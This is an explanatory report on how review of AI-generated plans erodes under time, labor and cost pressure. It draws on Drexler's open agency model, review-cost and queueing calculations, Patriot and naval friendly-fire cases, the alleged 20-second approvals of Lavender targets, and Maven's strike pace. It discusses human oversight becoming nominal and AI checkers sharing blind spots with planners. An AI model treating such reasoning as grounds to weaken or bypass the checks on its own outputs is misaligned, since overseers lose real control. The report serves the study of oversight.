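# Does review of AI-generated plans survive pressure for speed, low cost and competitive advantage?

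## What plan review is and what it costs

Plan review is any check, by a person or a machine, that can stop or change a proposed plan or action. An official who reads drawings before construction starts is reviewing a plan, and so is a program that refuses stock orders above a set size. Review takes time and labor, so people in a hurry or short of staff have always had a reason to do less of it. AI systems make this problem worse because they can produce plans much faster than people can read them.

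An open agency is a proposed way of using powerful AI safely in which separate systems or people propose plans, evaluate them and carry them out. It relies on review more than most such proposals do. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, named and described the idea in *The Open Agency Model* in February 2023.

### Separate jobs for proposing, judging and acting

In Drexler's open agency, people supply the goal as a prompt. Several generative models write competing plans, and a varied set of critics compares them and helps select one. Other systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, under a schedule and a budget, while monitors watch the results and prompt revisions. Most plans are discarded. Those that remain must be legible because a different system has to act on them, and Drexler considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection. He was arguing against the picture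 of advanced AI that had long dominated safety research, in which a single agent holds its own goals, plans internally and perhaps secretly, and then acts on its plans.

Drexler's everyday example is travel planning. Suppose a traveler asks for three days in Lisbon for under $1,500, arriving before noon on Monday. Three models each write an itinerary. A checking program finds that one itinerary leaves only 35 minutes between flights and that another exceeds the budget once baggage fees are included. The traveler reads the remaining itinerary, swaps the hotel and approves it. A booking program makes the reservations only after that approval, using a payment card with a $1,500 limit. If the flight has sold out, the program isn't authorized to change the plan and must return for a new one.

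The separation is between roles, and Drexler notes that one large model could fill all of them. A follow-up from March 2023, *Role Architectures*, adds that similar roles may need only different prompts. This makes the arrangement easy to set up but also easy to abandon, because merging the critic with the planner can be as simple as deleting a prompt.

Drexler's model fits best where the human equivalent calls for many skills coordinated over time, as in building a factory, deploying a communication system or developing a drug. Drexler argues that combining planning, management, reporting and auditing in one opaque process would cost a lot in such work without simplifying anything. For narrow tasks with "fast decision cycles", such as board games and driving, a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic.

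One commenter on the post tentatively read Drexler as granting that the coordination would be too expensive for fast tasks, but arguing that because it is already done for some tasks, it could be done for others. If that is the argument, it is weak, because a drug company's tolerance for years of coordination is little evidence that a help desk could tolerate the same. Nobody in the thread produced evidence that the coordination is affordable elsewhere. Another commenter asked whether open agencies would be fast or cheap enough to fill any economic niche. A reply said that they suit any use where somebody must answer for bad results, that the extra checking might take 10 to 20 times the hardware, and that the whole process could run in real time if AI models did the evaluating. The multiple is a guess. The last condition matters more, because the questioner had assumed that humans would judge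 the plans.

Drexler's answers to the cost problem also divide into labor and speed. On labor, *Role Architectures* says that cross-checks cost "GPU time rather than salaries", but it leaves the choice among plans to humans, so some salary costs remain. On speed, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), an earlier report by Drexler, accepts direct AI control of tactical tasks such as missile guidance and financial trading. It argues that strategic decisions leave people time to choose, and that a system able to make excellent decisions can equally well suggest excellent options. Its example is American nuclear strategy, which officials have planned and revised over decades, in advance of any attack, and which still provides for an immediate counterstrike.

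This is a good argument about nuclear strategy, but it applies less to ordinary work, where a code change or an insurance claim is neither a missile shot nor a grand strategy. The report also acknowledges that a decision maker under time pressure could scan a menu of options and make "a quick, gut choice". That keeps a human in charge, but it is a much weaker check than comparing plans on their merits.

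### Kinds of review, and how review erodes

Ex ante approval is a check that a plan must pass before anyone carries it out. An ex post audit reviews plans afterwards, often just a sample of them. An audit can't undo a mistaken demolition, but it may reveal a pattern of errors in time to change later decisions.

Oversight also differs in whether the system must wait for a person's approval. With a human in the loop, it does nothing until the person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless the person stops it, so if the person isn't paying attention, every action goes ahead. The terms are common in military writing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) uses "in the loop" for weapons that engage only targets a human operator has selected, and "on the loop" for weapons whose operators can monitor and halt an engagement. The human is "out of the loop" when a weapon,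 once activated, selects and engages targets with no further intervention.

A veto also has to arrive in time. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, compares the expected wait for a human operator with how long the action can still be easily undone. If the wait is longer, the escalation has failed, even if the operator has formal authority to veto the action. The remedies it lists are adding operators, narrowing the rules for what is escalated to them, blocking that type of action outright, or refusing by default.

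Erosion of review means a fall in how many plans reviewers check, how well they check them, or how independent they are of the planner. The formal rule may stay exactly as it was. Erosion takes four main forms:

- Skipping: some plans go ahead with no check at all.
- Skimming: the reviewer still opens every plan but gives it less time or attention.
- Automating: a program or model takes over from a person. This counts as erosion only if the replacement catches less or is less independent, and some replacements will do better than a tired human.
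- Merging: the planner, or something very close to it, judges its own plan.

Skimming is the hardest of these to see from outside, because the reviewer still signs off on the plan. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, cites some evidence from research on patent examiners, whose promotions cut the hours they get for each application. After promotion they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less valid on average. At the extreme, skimming becomes nominal review, in which the organization still requires and records the check but nobody really examines the plan.

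Automating plan review can have much the same effect as merging the planner and reviewer. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using AI to check AI output can create false confidence when the planner and checker share blind spots. A separate checking program may then provide little or no independent review.

### When review is worth its price

Labor cost is the reviewer's time, or the computing bill if the reviewer is a machine. Delay, also called latency, is the time that review adds between proposing a plan and carrying it out, including any time the plan spends waiting for the reviewer to get to it. Review of a plan pays when

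p·d·L > c + t·v

where p is the chance that the plan is harmful, d the chance that review catches the harm, L the loss if it goes through, c the labor cost, t the delay, and v the value lost per unit of delay.

In a hypothetical example, an AI purchasing system at a manufacturer proposes orders for parts. Two orders in a hundred are badly wrong, a careful buyer catches 60% of those, and a wrong order costs $50,000. Reviewing an order is then worth 0.02 × 0.6 × $50,000, or $600. The buyer spends seven and a half minutes on it, which costs $10 at $80 an hour. Review delays the order by an hour in total, which costs another $200. So the company pays $210 to avoid an expected loss of $600.

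Now suppose a production line is standing idle for want of the part, and each hour costs $1,000. Review costs $1,010 and is still worth only $600. The order is as risky as before and the buyer is as likely to catch a bad one, but a manager who skips review has done the sum correctly. Review also costs more than it is worth if v stays at $200 but the buyer tires and catches only 20% of bad orders. It is then worth $200 and costs $210. A better planner has the same effect. If only one order in two hundred is bad and the buyer again catches 60% of them, review is worth $150, even though each bad order that gets through does as much damage as before.

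Few managers know their own d. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking how many planted errors reviewers find and how long they spend on each request. Without a test like this, a company can keep paying for reviews that no longer catch any errors.

The condition leaves out false alarms, which add to the cost of review by stopping harmless plans, and deterrence, since planners who expect a check may submit better work. A bigger problem is that a company deciding for itself whether to review will count only its own losses in L. If customers bear $40,000 of the $50,000, reviewing an order is worth only $120 to the manufacturer, so dropping review looks sensible. Catalini and colleagues argue more generally that firms deploying AI agents unverified keep the gains and pass on part of the risk, so unverified deployment can be "privately rational" while being bad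 for everyone else. These losses to others are the basic case for making some reviews compulsory.

### How a queue multiplies the delay

In the purchasing example the hour's delay was a given. Really it depends on how busy the reviewer is. If a reviewer can handle μ plans an hour (the throughput) and receives λ plans an hour, the average plan spends 1/(μ − λ) hours in the system, counting both the wait and the review. The formula assumes one reviewer, plans that arrive at random, and review times that vary randomly around their average. For a reviewer who can handle eight an hour:

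| Plans arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 15 minutes |
| 7 | 87.5% | 1 hour |
| 7.8 | 97.5% | 5 hours |

Raising the arrival rate from four plans an hour to seven adds 45 minutes to the average delay. Raising it from seven to 7.8 adds another four hours. At eight or more plans an hour, the backlog grows without limit, so there is no stable average.

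The buyer in the example was receiving seven orders an hour. At 7.8 orders an hour, the delay alone costs $1,000 an order, and review is no longer worthwhile, even though the orders themselves, the buyer and the price of an hour haven't changed. AI planners raise the rate at which plans arrive for review. Catalini and colleagues describe a cost of automation that falls with computing power, while the cost of verification stays tied to human time.

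The best remedy in this example is a second buyer. Average time in the system drops to about ten minutes, wages plus delay come to roughly $53 an order, and the buyers still catch 60% of the bad orders. If there is a hiring freeze, or no one else knows the parts, the one buyer could spend five minutes on each order instead of seven and a half. Orders would then clear in about 14 minutes, and even if the catch rate halved, review would be worth $300 and cost about $54. Skimming would be much better than careful review with a five-hour backlog.

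Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, reach a similar result with a fuller model, in which reviewers look at warning signs and decide how long to spend on each AI draft. The best policy is to check a draft only when its chance of error exceeds a threshold, equal to the value of reviewer time divided by the product of review's effectiveness and the loss from an error. Congestion raises this threshold by making reviewer time more valuable, since every minute on one draft delays all the others. In their worked example, making risky drafts more common raises the threshold from about 11% to 33%. A draft with a 50% chance of being wrong then gets about 13 minutes of review instead of 46, and one with a 20% chance gets none instead of 19. The model includes no laziness or fatigue, and the team is busy only 62% of the time in the riskier setting. The parameters were chosen, not measured in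 a workplace, but the example shows that reviewers can sensibly check less when more of the drafts are bad.

Errors missed in review also create repair work later. Bartolucci and Vivo compare manual tasks that take an hour on average with AI-assisted tasks that average 51 minutes, including review and later repairs. The time needed for AI-assisted tasks varies much more, since most need a quick look and a few need long repairs. When one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait before work starts of about 42 minutes with AI and 33 minutes without it. The saving in average time outweighs the greater variation only when more than roughly three tasks arrive every four hours.

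An organization can keep its review standard fixed even as the backlog grows. *Flow-by-Flow* states that oversight becomes nominal when the number of outputs, multiplied by the reviewer time each one needs, exceeds the reviewer time available. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a maximum load per reviewer, beyond which the organization must slow the system, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Slowing the system protects d but adds delay, so it works only where someone is willing to accept that delay.

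The first cases are those where time is short: air and missile defense, the selection of bombing targets, and stock trading. The next are those where labor is short: coding agents that repeatedly ask for approval, models that stand in for human approvers, code review, and health insurance. The report then covers deliberate ways of reviewing less: approving a whole class of actions in advance, sending only risky plans to people, or relaxing the check after a good record. It ends with competition between AI companies, where one company moving faster can make delay a greater disadvantage for everyone else.

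## Air and missile defense: approving a shot in minutes or seconds

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects, and its computer classifies each one as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or something else. A small crew in a van watches the screens. The plan under review is a single shot, and the reviewer has a few minutes at most.

Crews can run Patriot in two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends a shot but fires only if an operator authorizes it, so the operator is "in the loop." In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator stops it, so the operator is "on the loop." The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

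John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked with Patriot on and off for more than 35 years and has written the fullest public account of how crews use it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that once a crew selects automatic mode, they have few chances to influence what the computer does.

The speed of ballistic missiles pushed crews toward automatic mode. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of slides by an MIT student, gives flight times of six to seven minutes for Iraq's Al Hussein missile and three to four for its Al Samoud. Detecting the launch takes about 20 seconds. The crew then spends 10 to 60 seconds verifying the target, and choosing a launcher and loading its data takes another 20. The interceptor therefore leaves the ground after 50 to 100 seconds, and all of the variation comes from the human check. Against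 a missile that lands in three minutes, a crew that took the full 60 seconds to verify the target would use up more than half the flight before launching the interceptor, which would then need time to reach the missile.

### How crews came to trust automatic mode

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles. Once a human gave the go-ahead, Safeguard's computer ran the battle. Hawley considers this reasonable for a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower, busier airspace, where a computer is more likely to mistake one object for another. Early studies that Hawley worked on found Patriot's logic too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

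Upgrades from 1988 onward gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. When Iraq fired Scuds at Saudi Arabia and Israel in the 1991 Gulf War, semi-automatic mode was too slow, so crews switched to automatic. The Army at first announced that Patriot had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) reports that the Army lowered its estimate within a year to 79% over Saudi Arabia and 40% over Israel, and that congressional auditors later put the share of engaged Scuds that Patriot destroyed at 9%. If the auditors were right, most of the apparent successes that won the Army over to automatic mode were measurement errors.

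Even an accurate count of Scuds would not have measured the risk to friendly aircraft. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) mentions several anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991. Patriot hit none of them, and the Army came out of the war confident. It then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. Operational tests kept showing that the software misclassified tracks, but Hawley reports that this information never reached operator training. The prevailing culture instead stressed "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

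The rule that a human must be in control had not changed. Operators were still at the controls and could stop a shot, but they had become less likely to recognize a bad one. Hawley is not a neutral source, having warned the Army about this in a 1992 paper without effect. But the official inquiries into what happened next also found fault with the training.

### Two friendly aircraft in eleven shots

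On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to an air base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the system that should have answered an electronic "friend or foe" query had failed, probably from a loss of power, and no warning had appeared in the cockpit.

As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Those criteria covered missiles from around the world and were much broader than the known Iraqi threat required. The aircraft appeared on the Patriot crew's screen as a missile coming straight at them. The crew queried it and got no answer. They had no codes loaded for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Their communications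 equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighboring battery. They fired in self-defense and killed both airmen.

The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds. Either way, they had little to examine, because the battery relied on a single means of identification, which had failed, according to *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013). Waiting might still have saved the Tornado, since the inquiry concluded that the software would probably have reclassified it as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed procedure. This finding is the more worrying of the two because the procedure called for speed.

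Some Patriot units then added their own check. They kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so it couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each shot.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at a battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and already had a target, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's own seeker, searching for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot died. In semi-automatic mode the same order would not have launched an interceptor, so review of the shot had depended on the director remembering, under pressure, which mode the batteries were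 in.

In other accounts, people played a larger part in the error. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's conclusion that two batteries and a command center had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. A 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, describes an operator who approved the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". The accounts therefore differ on whether someone approved the shot without checking it or nobody meant to approve it at all. Hawley's version carries some weight because he had interviewed people involved with Patriot and read the boards' documents, but the public record doesn't settle the matter.

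An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so. None of the attacking missiles did damage. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Two mistaken engagements in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, an error rate that would look excellent in most tests. But there were so few real missiles to shoot at that those two mistakes made up 18% of all engagements.

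The board concluded that largely automatic operation by crews the Army had trained to trust the software would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. It called for more operator control. It also wanted the Pentagon to fix the friend-or-foe system, which had performed badly in many training exercises, and to set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. Unlike review, these two measures help even when nobody has time to check, because they reduce the number of bad shots the computer proposes.

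Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory traced the errors to the system's design. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without checking whether people could do it. The operators then showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when available evidence contradicts it. The general who asked for the study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Anyone would find it hard to stay alert through long uneventful periods, and people who approve the actions of coding agents have the same problem.

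### Moving approval to the Air Force

Patriot units operate under Air Force control. After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew their authority to fire on their own, even in self-defense, so a unit could engage only when an Air Force controller specifically authorized it. This was a strict form of ex ante approval, with a reviewer outside the unit that proposed the shot.

Patriot fired no more missiles in that war, so the fact that it hit no more friendly aircraft is only weak evidence for the new rule. Ballistic missiles often arrive before a crew can request permission to fire and get a reply, so in Hawley's judgment the rule in effect "took Patriot out of the fight". There were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down, so the war didn't show how much harm the rule could do.

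Under later Army procedure, crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode but typically engage ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode, according to the Army manual that Brookings quotes. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still kept the authority for every Patriot shot. Automatic engagement can coexist with that authority if commanders use rules of engagement to approve a whole class of actions in advance.

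Dividing targets this way puts human review where there is most time for it, but it relies on the software to classify each target correctly. In 2003 the software classified both friendly aircraft as missiles, so a rule requiring manual mode for aircraft wouldn't have protected either of them. It classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that crews still typically engage automatically.

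### The case for automatic fire

In the purchasing example, every hour of delay added to the cost of review. In missile defense, delay does no harm as long as an interceptor can still reach the missile. Approval even a second after that has the same effect as refusal, because the interceptor can no longer stop the missile from destroying what it hits.

The two possible mistakes also differ greatly in how many people they could kill. Bertuccelli's slides put the possible deaths in the thousands for failing to stop a missile and at fewer than ten for shooting down a friendly aircraft. Suppose a missile would kill 1,000 people, a mistaken shot would kill a crew of two, the interceptor always hits, and there is no time to learn more. Firing then saves lives on average if the chance that the target is a missile exceeds about one in 500. If the missile would kill only ten people, the chance has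 to exceed one in six.

Patriot's record in 2003 meets both thresholds for ballistic missiles. Of the ten tracks American units engaged as ballistic missiles, nine were ballistic missiles. The one track they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that the argument for automatic fire is much stronger for ballistic missiles than for Patriot's other targets.

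The case for automation is even stronger when many missiles arrive together. If ten come within reach in one minute, a single operator has six seconds for each. Despite his criticisms, Hawley accepts that a high level of automation is clearly necessary against such an attack. He adds that operators who trust the system too little and supervise it too closely could be overwhelmed and fail to defend anything.

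But Iraq launched no such attack in 2003. Patriot engaged a missile about once every three days on average, among thousands of friendly flights. A crew could in principle have stayed in semi-automatic mode and switched when an attack began, but they would then have had one more decision to make in the same few minutes. A mode between the two would have been better, but Patriot's designers hadn't provided one.

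### People deciding, and still firing at the wrong target

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The captain decided to fire because he believed an Iranian fighter was attacking. His ship was fighting small Iranian boats at the time, and only about seven minutes passed between the airliner's takeoff and the missile launch. Navy investigators later found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing normally, while crew members were reporting that it was descending toward them. Under pressure, the crew had misreported correct computer data, the reverse of what happened with Patriot in 2003. Hawley lists the Vincennes among several widely discussed failures that were missing from the Army's human-factors documents on Patriot.

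In a more recent case, people and equipment failed together. Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had responded to American airstrikes with drones and missiles sooner than the crew expected. Fortune (2024) reported that earlier attacks of this kind had left sailors just seconds to decide.

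The problems began hours earlier, when the data link that ships and jets use to share their positions failed for three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times, which drew on the Navy's investigation. The ship's friend-or-foe system was also faulty, and the sailors on watch didn't know it, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. They believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. They labeled the two jets "unknown", and the ship then engaged them as incoming missiles.

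The first crew ejected before the missile struck their jet. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet, and the ship targeted a third but didn't fire. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The people who could stop a shot were still working out what was happening, so their power to do so had little value.

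The Navy's investigation, published in December 2025, found the commanding officer's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). Taken together, the information available on the ship should have led him to hold fire. Investigators also blamed sailors throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, not voicing concerns and relying too much on the ship's technology. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the rest of its group, which left little chance to practice together.

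So a human decision to fire is not necessarily an independent one. The Gettysburg's captain made the decision with a team whose job included challenging mistakes, but they all relied on the same faulty information. Automatic fire would probably have done no better, since it would have used the same identification data. On the Vincennes, a system that gave proper weight to the airliner's climb might have held fire, though nobody can test that now.

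In response, the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis system and began 15 training initiatives. It also found the friend-or-foe problem on other ships. The fleet commander admitted that he had failed to assess the combined risk of poor equipment and limited proficiency. He wrote that an accurate assessment would have inspired "a questioning attitude" and more effective backup for the carrier group's operations.

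The friendly-fire losses of aircraft in the 2026 war with Iran do not yet add to the evidence on approval. On 2 March, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in what US Central Command called an apparent case of friendly fire by Kuwaiti air defenses. On 4 December, an F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after another American aircraft apparently fired on it by mistake. Abraham, in *Iran war*, reports only preliminary findings on the F-16 and does not say who approved the shots in either incident, or how.

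### What would make supervision real

American air and missile defense units have operated for decades under a requirement for "positive human control", a term nobody has clearly defined. Hawley says that in practice it can mean little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station", in which case review is only nominal. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is effectively fully automated.

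Hawley sets three conditions for doing better:

- Crews must accept that the system makes mistakes, and learn from experience when they can trust it.
- Training must build real expertise through hard cases, not drills that operators can complete by rote.
- Developers must test the system with its operators early enough to change the design if people can't do what it asks of them.

The Army had neglected the last of these for years. It knew that the software misclassified tracks and assumed that operators would compensate, but it never tested whether they could. It was therefore relying on a value of d, in the earlier cost calculation, that nobody had measured.

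Even these conditions may not be enough. Hawley says he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous system. People are very poor at watching for rare failures and stepping in at the right moment, and he calls reliable supervision of this kind "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects.

Procedures have changed more than training. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes Weapon Safe, an added feature that requires operators to consent explicitly before an engagement. This gives commanders what they had wanted from standby without the misleading term "ready". The Army also tested a new coordination center at battalion level, to give the people deciding on a shot more information than two soldiers in a van could gather. During that test, in 2006, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft and the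 conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", Hawley writes.

Hawley's team and the Air Defense School ran a successful demonstration course in which expert operators coached crews through deliberate practice. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to restructure its teaching around the method. After a later test, the Pentagon's director of operational testing reported that operating Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

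By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong. It had added oversight to the chain of command and trained operators on incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught them to question the computer's classification of a target. But Hawley found that courses weren't much longer, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming proficient. Operators testing new Patriot software still made the same kinds of errors, especially when events didn't follow the script.

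## Selecting bombing targets: when the time limit is chosen

An air force choosing what to bomb usually sets its own deadline, unlike a Patriot crew, which has only minutes to respond to an incoming missile. A weapons depot will generally still be there tomorrow, so ten more minutes of checking only slows the campaign. When officers approve strikes on houses in seconds, it is usually because someone wants more strikes. Some targets do move, such as a missile launcher that drives off after firing, and for those an attacker can have nearly as little time as a defender.

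### Twenty seconds per name

The best-known allegation of this kind comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and another Israeli outlet, Local Call. Its sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war, described Lavender as a program that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, based on their resemblance to known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Four of the officers said it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior.

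The officers said that in earlier wars the army attacked people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after lengthy cross-checking of the evidence against each one. After Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, but it couldn't investigate tens of thousands of people this way. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's names and found that it was right about 90% of them. From then on, the officers said, the army let staff adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

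The only remaining check on a junior suspect's identity was whether he was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said he spent 20 seconds on each name and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." The check could not reveal whether Lavender had marked the wrong man. B. said a common error occurred when a militant gave his phone to a son or brother, whom the army would then bomb at home with his family. An assessment of the expected civilian deaths still had to follow the identity check.

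Checking a sample is a sensible way to estimate an error rate, but the estimate holds only for the threshold in use at the time. B. said that on days with too few targets, officers attacked people with lower ratings. He also said that the army at times defined "Hamas operative" so broadly that Lavender marked police officers and civil defense workers. If he is right, the true error rate at those times was probably above 10%.

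The Israeli military (IDF 2024) rejects this account. In a description last updated in October 2026, it calls Lavender a database that cross-references existing intelligence and says nobody may identify a target from it alone. According to the IDF, a human analyst must identify each target, an authorized intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

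Both sides therefore agree that Lavender exists and that analysts use it to connect people with armed groups. The 20-second reviews, the check that the target was a man, the 10% error rate and the 37,000 names are allegations by unnamed officers. Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage isn't independent confirmation.

Some evidence doesn't depend on these witnesses. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of the AI center at Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. He described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, ranked them and applied a threshold. His description appears to conflict with the denial that the military uses such predictions, though he also insisted that people make the final decisions.

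Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal analysis, finds the two accounts partly compatible and asks what happens after the software's initial screening. The IDF mostly describes its rules, while the officers describe what they did, so review may have eroded without any change in the rules, though the IDF maintains that its analysts follow them. Records of how long analysts spent on each name would settle much of the argument, but the IDF's account gives no times.

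If B.'s figures are right, lack of time doesn't explain why he spent only 20 seconds on each name. He said he reviewed "dozens" of names a day. Four dozen names take 16 minutes at 20 seconds each and eight hours, one analyst's working day, at ten minutes each. Spending ten minutes on each of 37,000 names would take about 6,200 hours, or a little over ten days for 50 analysts on 12-hour shifts. Ten minutes is still far less than the old process took. But if 10% of the names were wrong, even a check that caught half the errors would prevent one mistaken attack for every 200 minutes of analysts' time.

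One officer defended the choice by saying that a junior militant wasn't worth the manpower. But B. said that superiors shouted for more targets and that officers got through the ones they had very quickly. The army kept running out of targets, so it had time to check them. The officers who set the standard could ignore the harm an error did to the man and his family, like the manufacturer whose customers bear most of the loss from a bad order.

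### Maven and the time it saves

The US military's Maven Smart System covers more of the process, from finding a target to ordering the strike. Its main software contractor is Palantir, a data analytics company. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map, where AI models draw a box around each possible target. A user can select a target, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Human analysts are still responsible for checking the AI's labels.

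The most widely quoted figures on Maven come from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an American cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. Army leaders hope firing units will make 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. The study does not report that any unit has reached this rate.

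Fewer staff need not mean less checking. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was the founding director of Project Maven, said in a March 2026 interview that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. Suppose each target took 100 minutes, and software eliminates the 97 minutes of gathering. An analyst could then spend ten minutes analyzing each target, more than three times as long as before, and still handle ten times as many targets, or keep to three minutes and handle 33 times as many. Both are possible with the software, so the time spent on each target depends on what commanders ask for.

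### The war with Iran

American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) credits the first-day figure to the Washington Post. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, cites US Central Command's count of more than 13,000 targets within 38 days.

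Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that AI had helped cut processes from hours or days to seconds. He was speaking of processes in general, and none of these figures measures how long anyone spent approving a strike, but they allow a rough calculation. If N targets a day go to R reviewers who each work H hours, each target gets 60RH/N minutes. The table assumes 20 reviewers, the size of the cell in the Army exercises, working 12-hour shifts. Its last row assumes a force kept up the Army's hoped-for pace all day.

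| Pace | Targets per day | Time per target with 20 reviewers | Reviewers needed for a ten-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 38-day average | 342 | 42 minutes | 5 |
| Iran, first day | 1,000 | 14 minutes | 14 |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | 24,000 | 36 seconds | 334 |

These staff numbers are minimums because they leave reviewers no spare time, and the first two rows count only the targets that American forces struck. Reviewers also have to examine the proposals they reject. If they rejected four for every one they approved, the first day would have needed 70 reviewers, which is still a small fraction of the roughly 2,000 people whom Maven made unnecessary in the exercises.

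The pace of the Iran war doesn't by itself show that targets were reviewed in name only. The US military could easily afford enough staff to properly check each of 1,000 targets struck in a day. The United States and Israel also chose the date of the attack, which gave them time beforehand to check any target that couldn't move.

The first day's strikes hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attack killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. American officials have confirmed US involvement to several news organizations, which blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings, so AI's part in the error remains unproven. If outdated intelligence was the cause, more time would have helped only if the reviewer used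 it to look for newer information, because comparing the target with its existing file would not have revealed the error.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review the intelligence and that mistakes would follow. In July, Cooper reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that his forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets. As in Gaza, nearing the end of the list weakens the case for having hurried through it, except for targets that might have moved or fired first.

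### The case for speed

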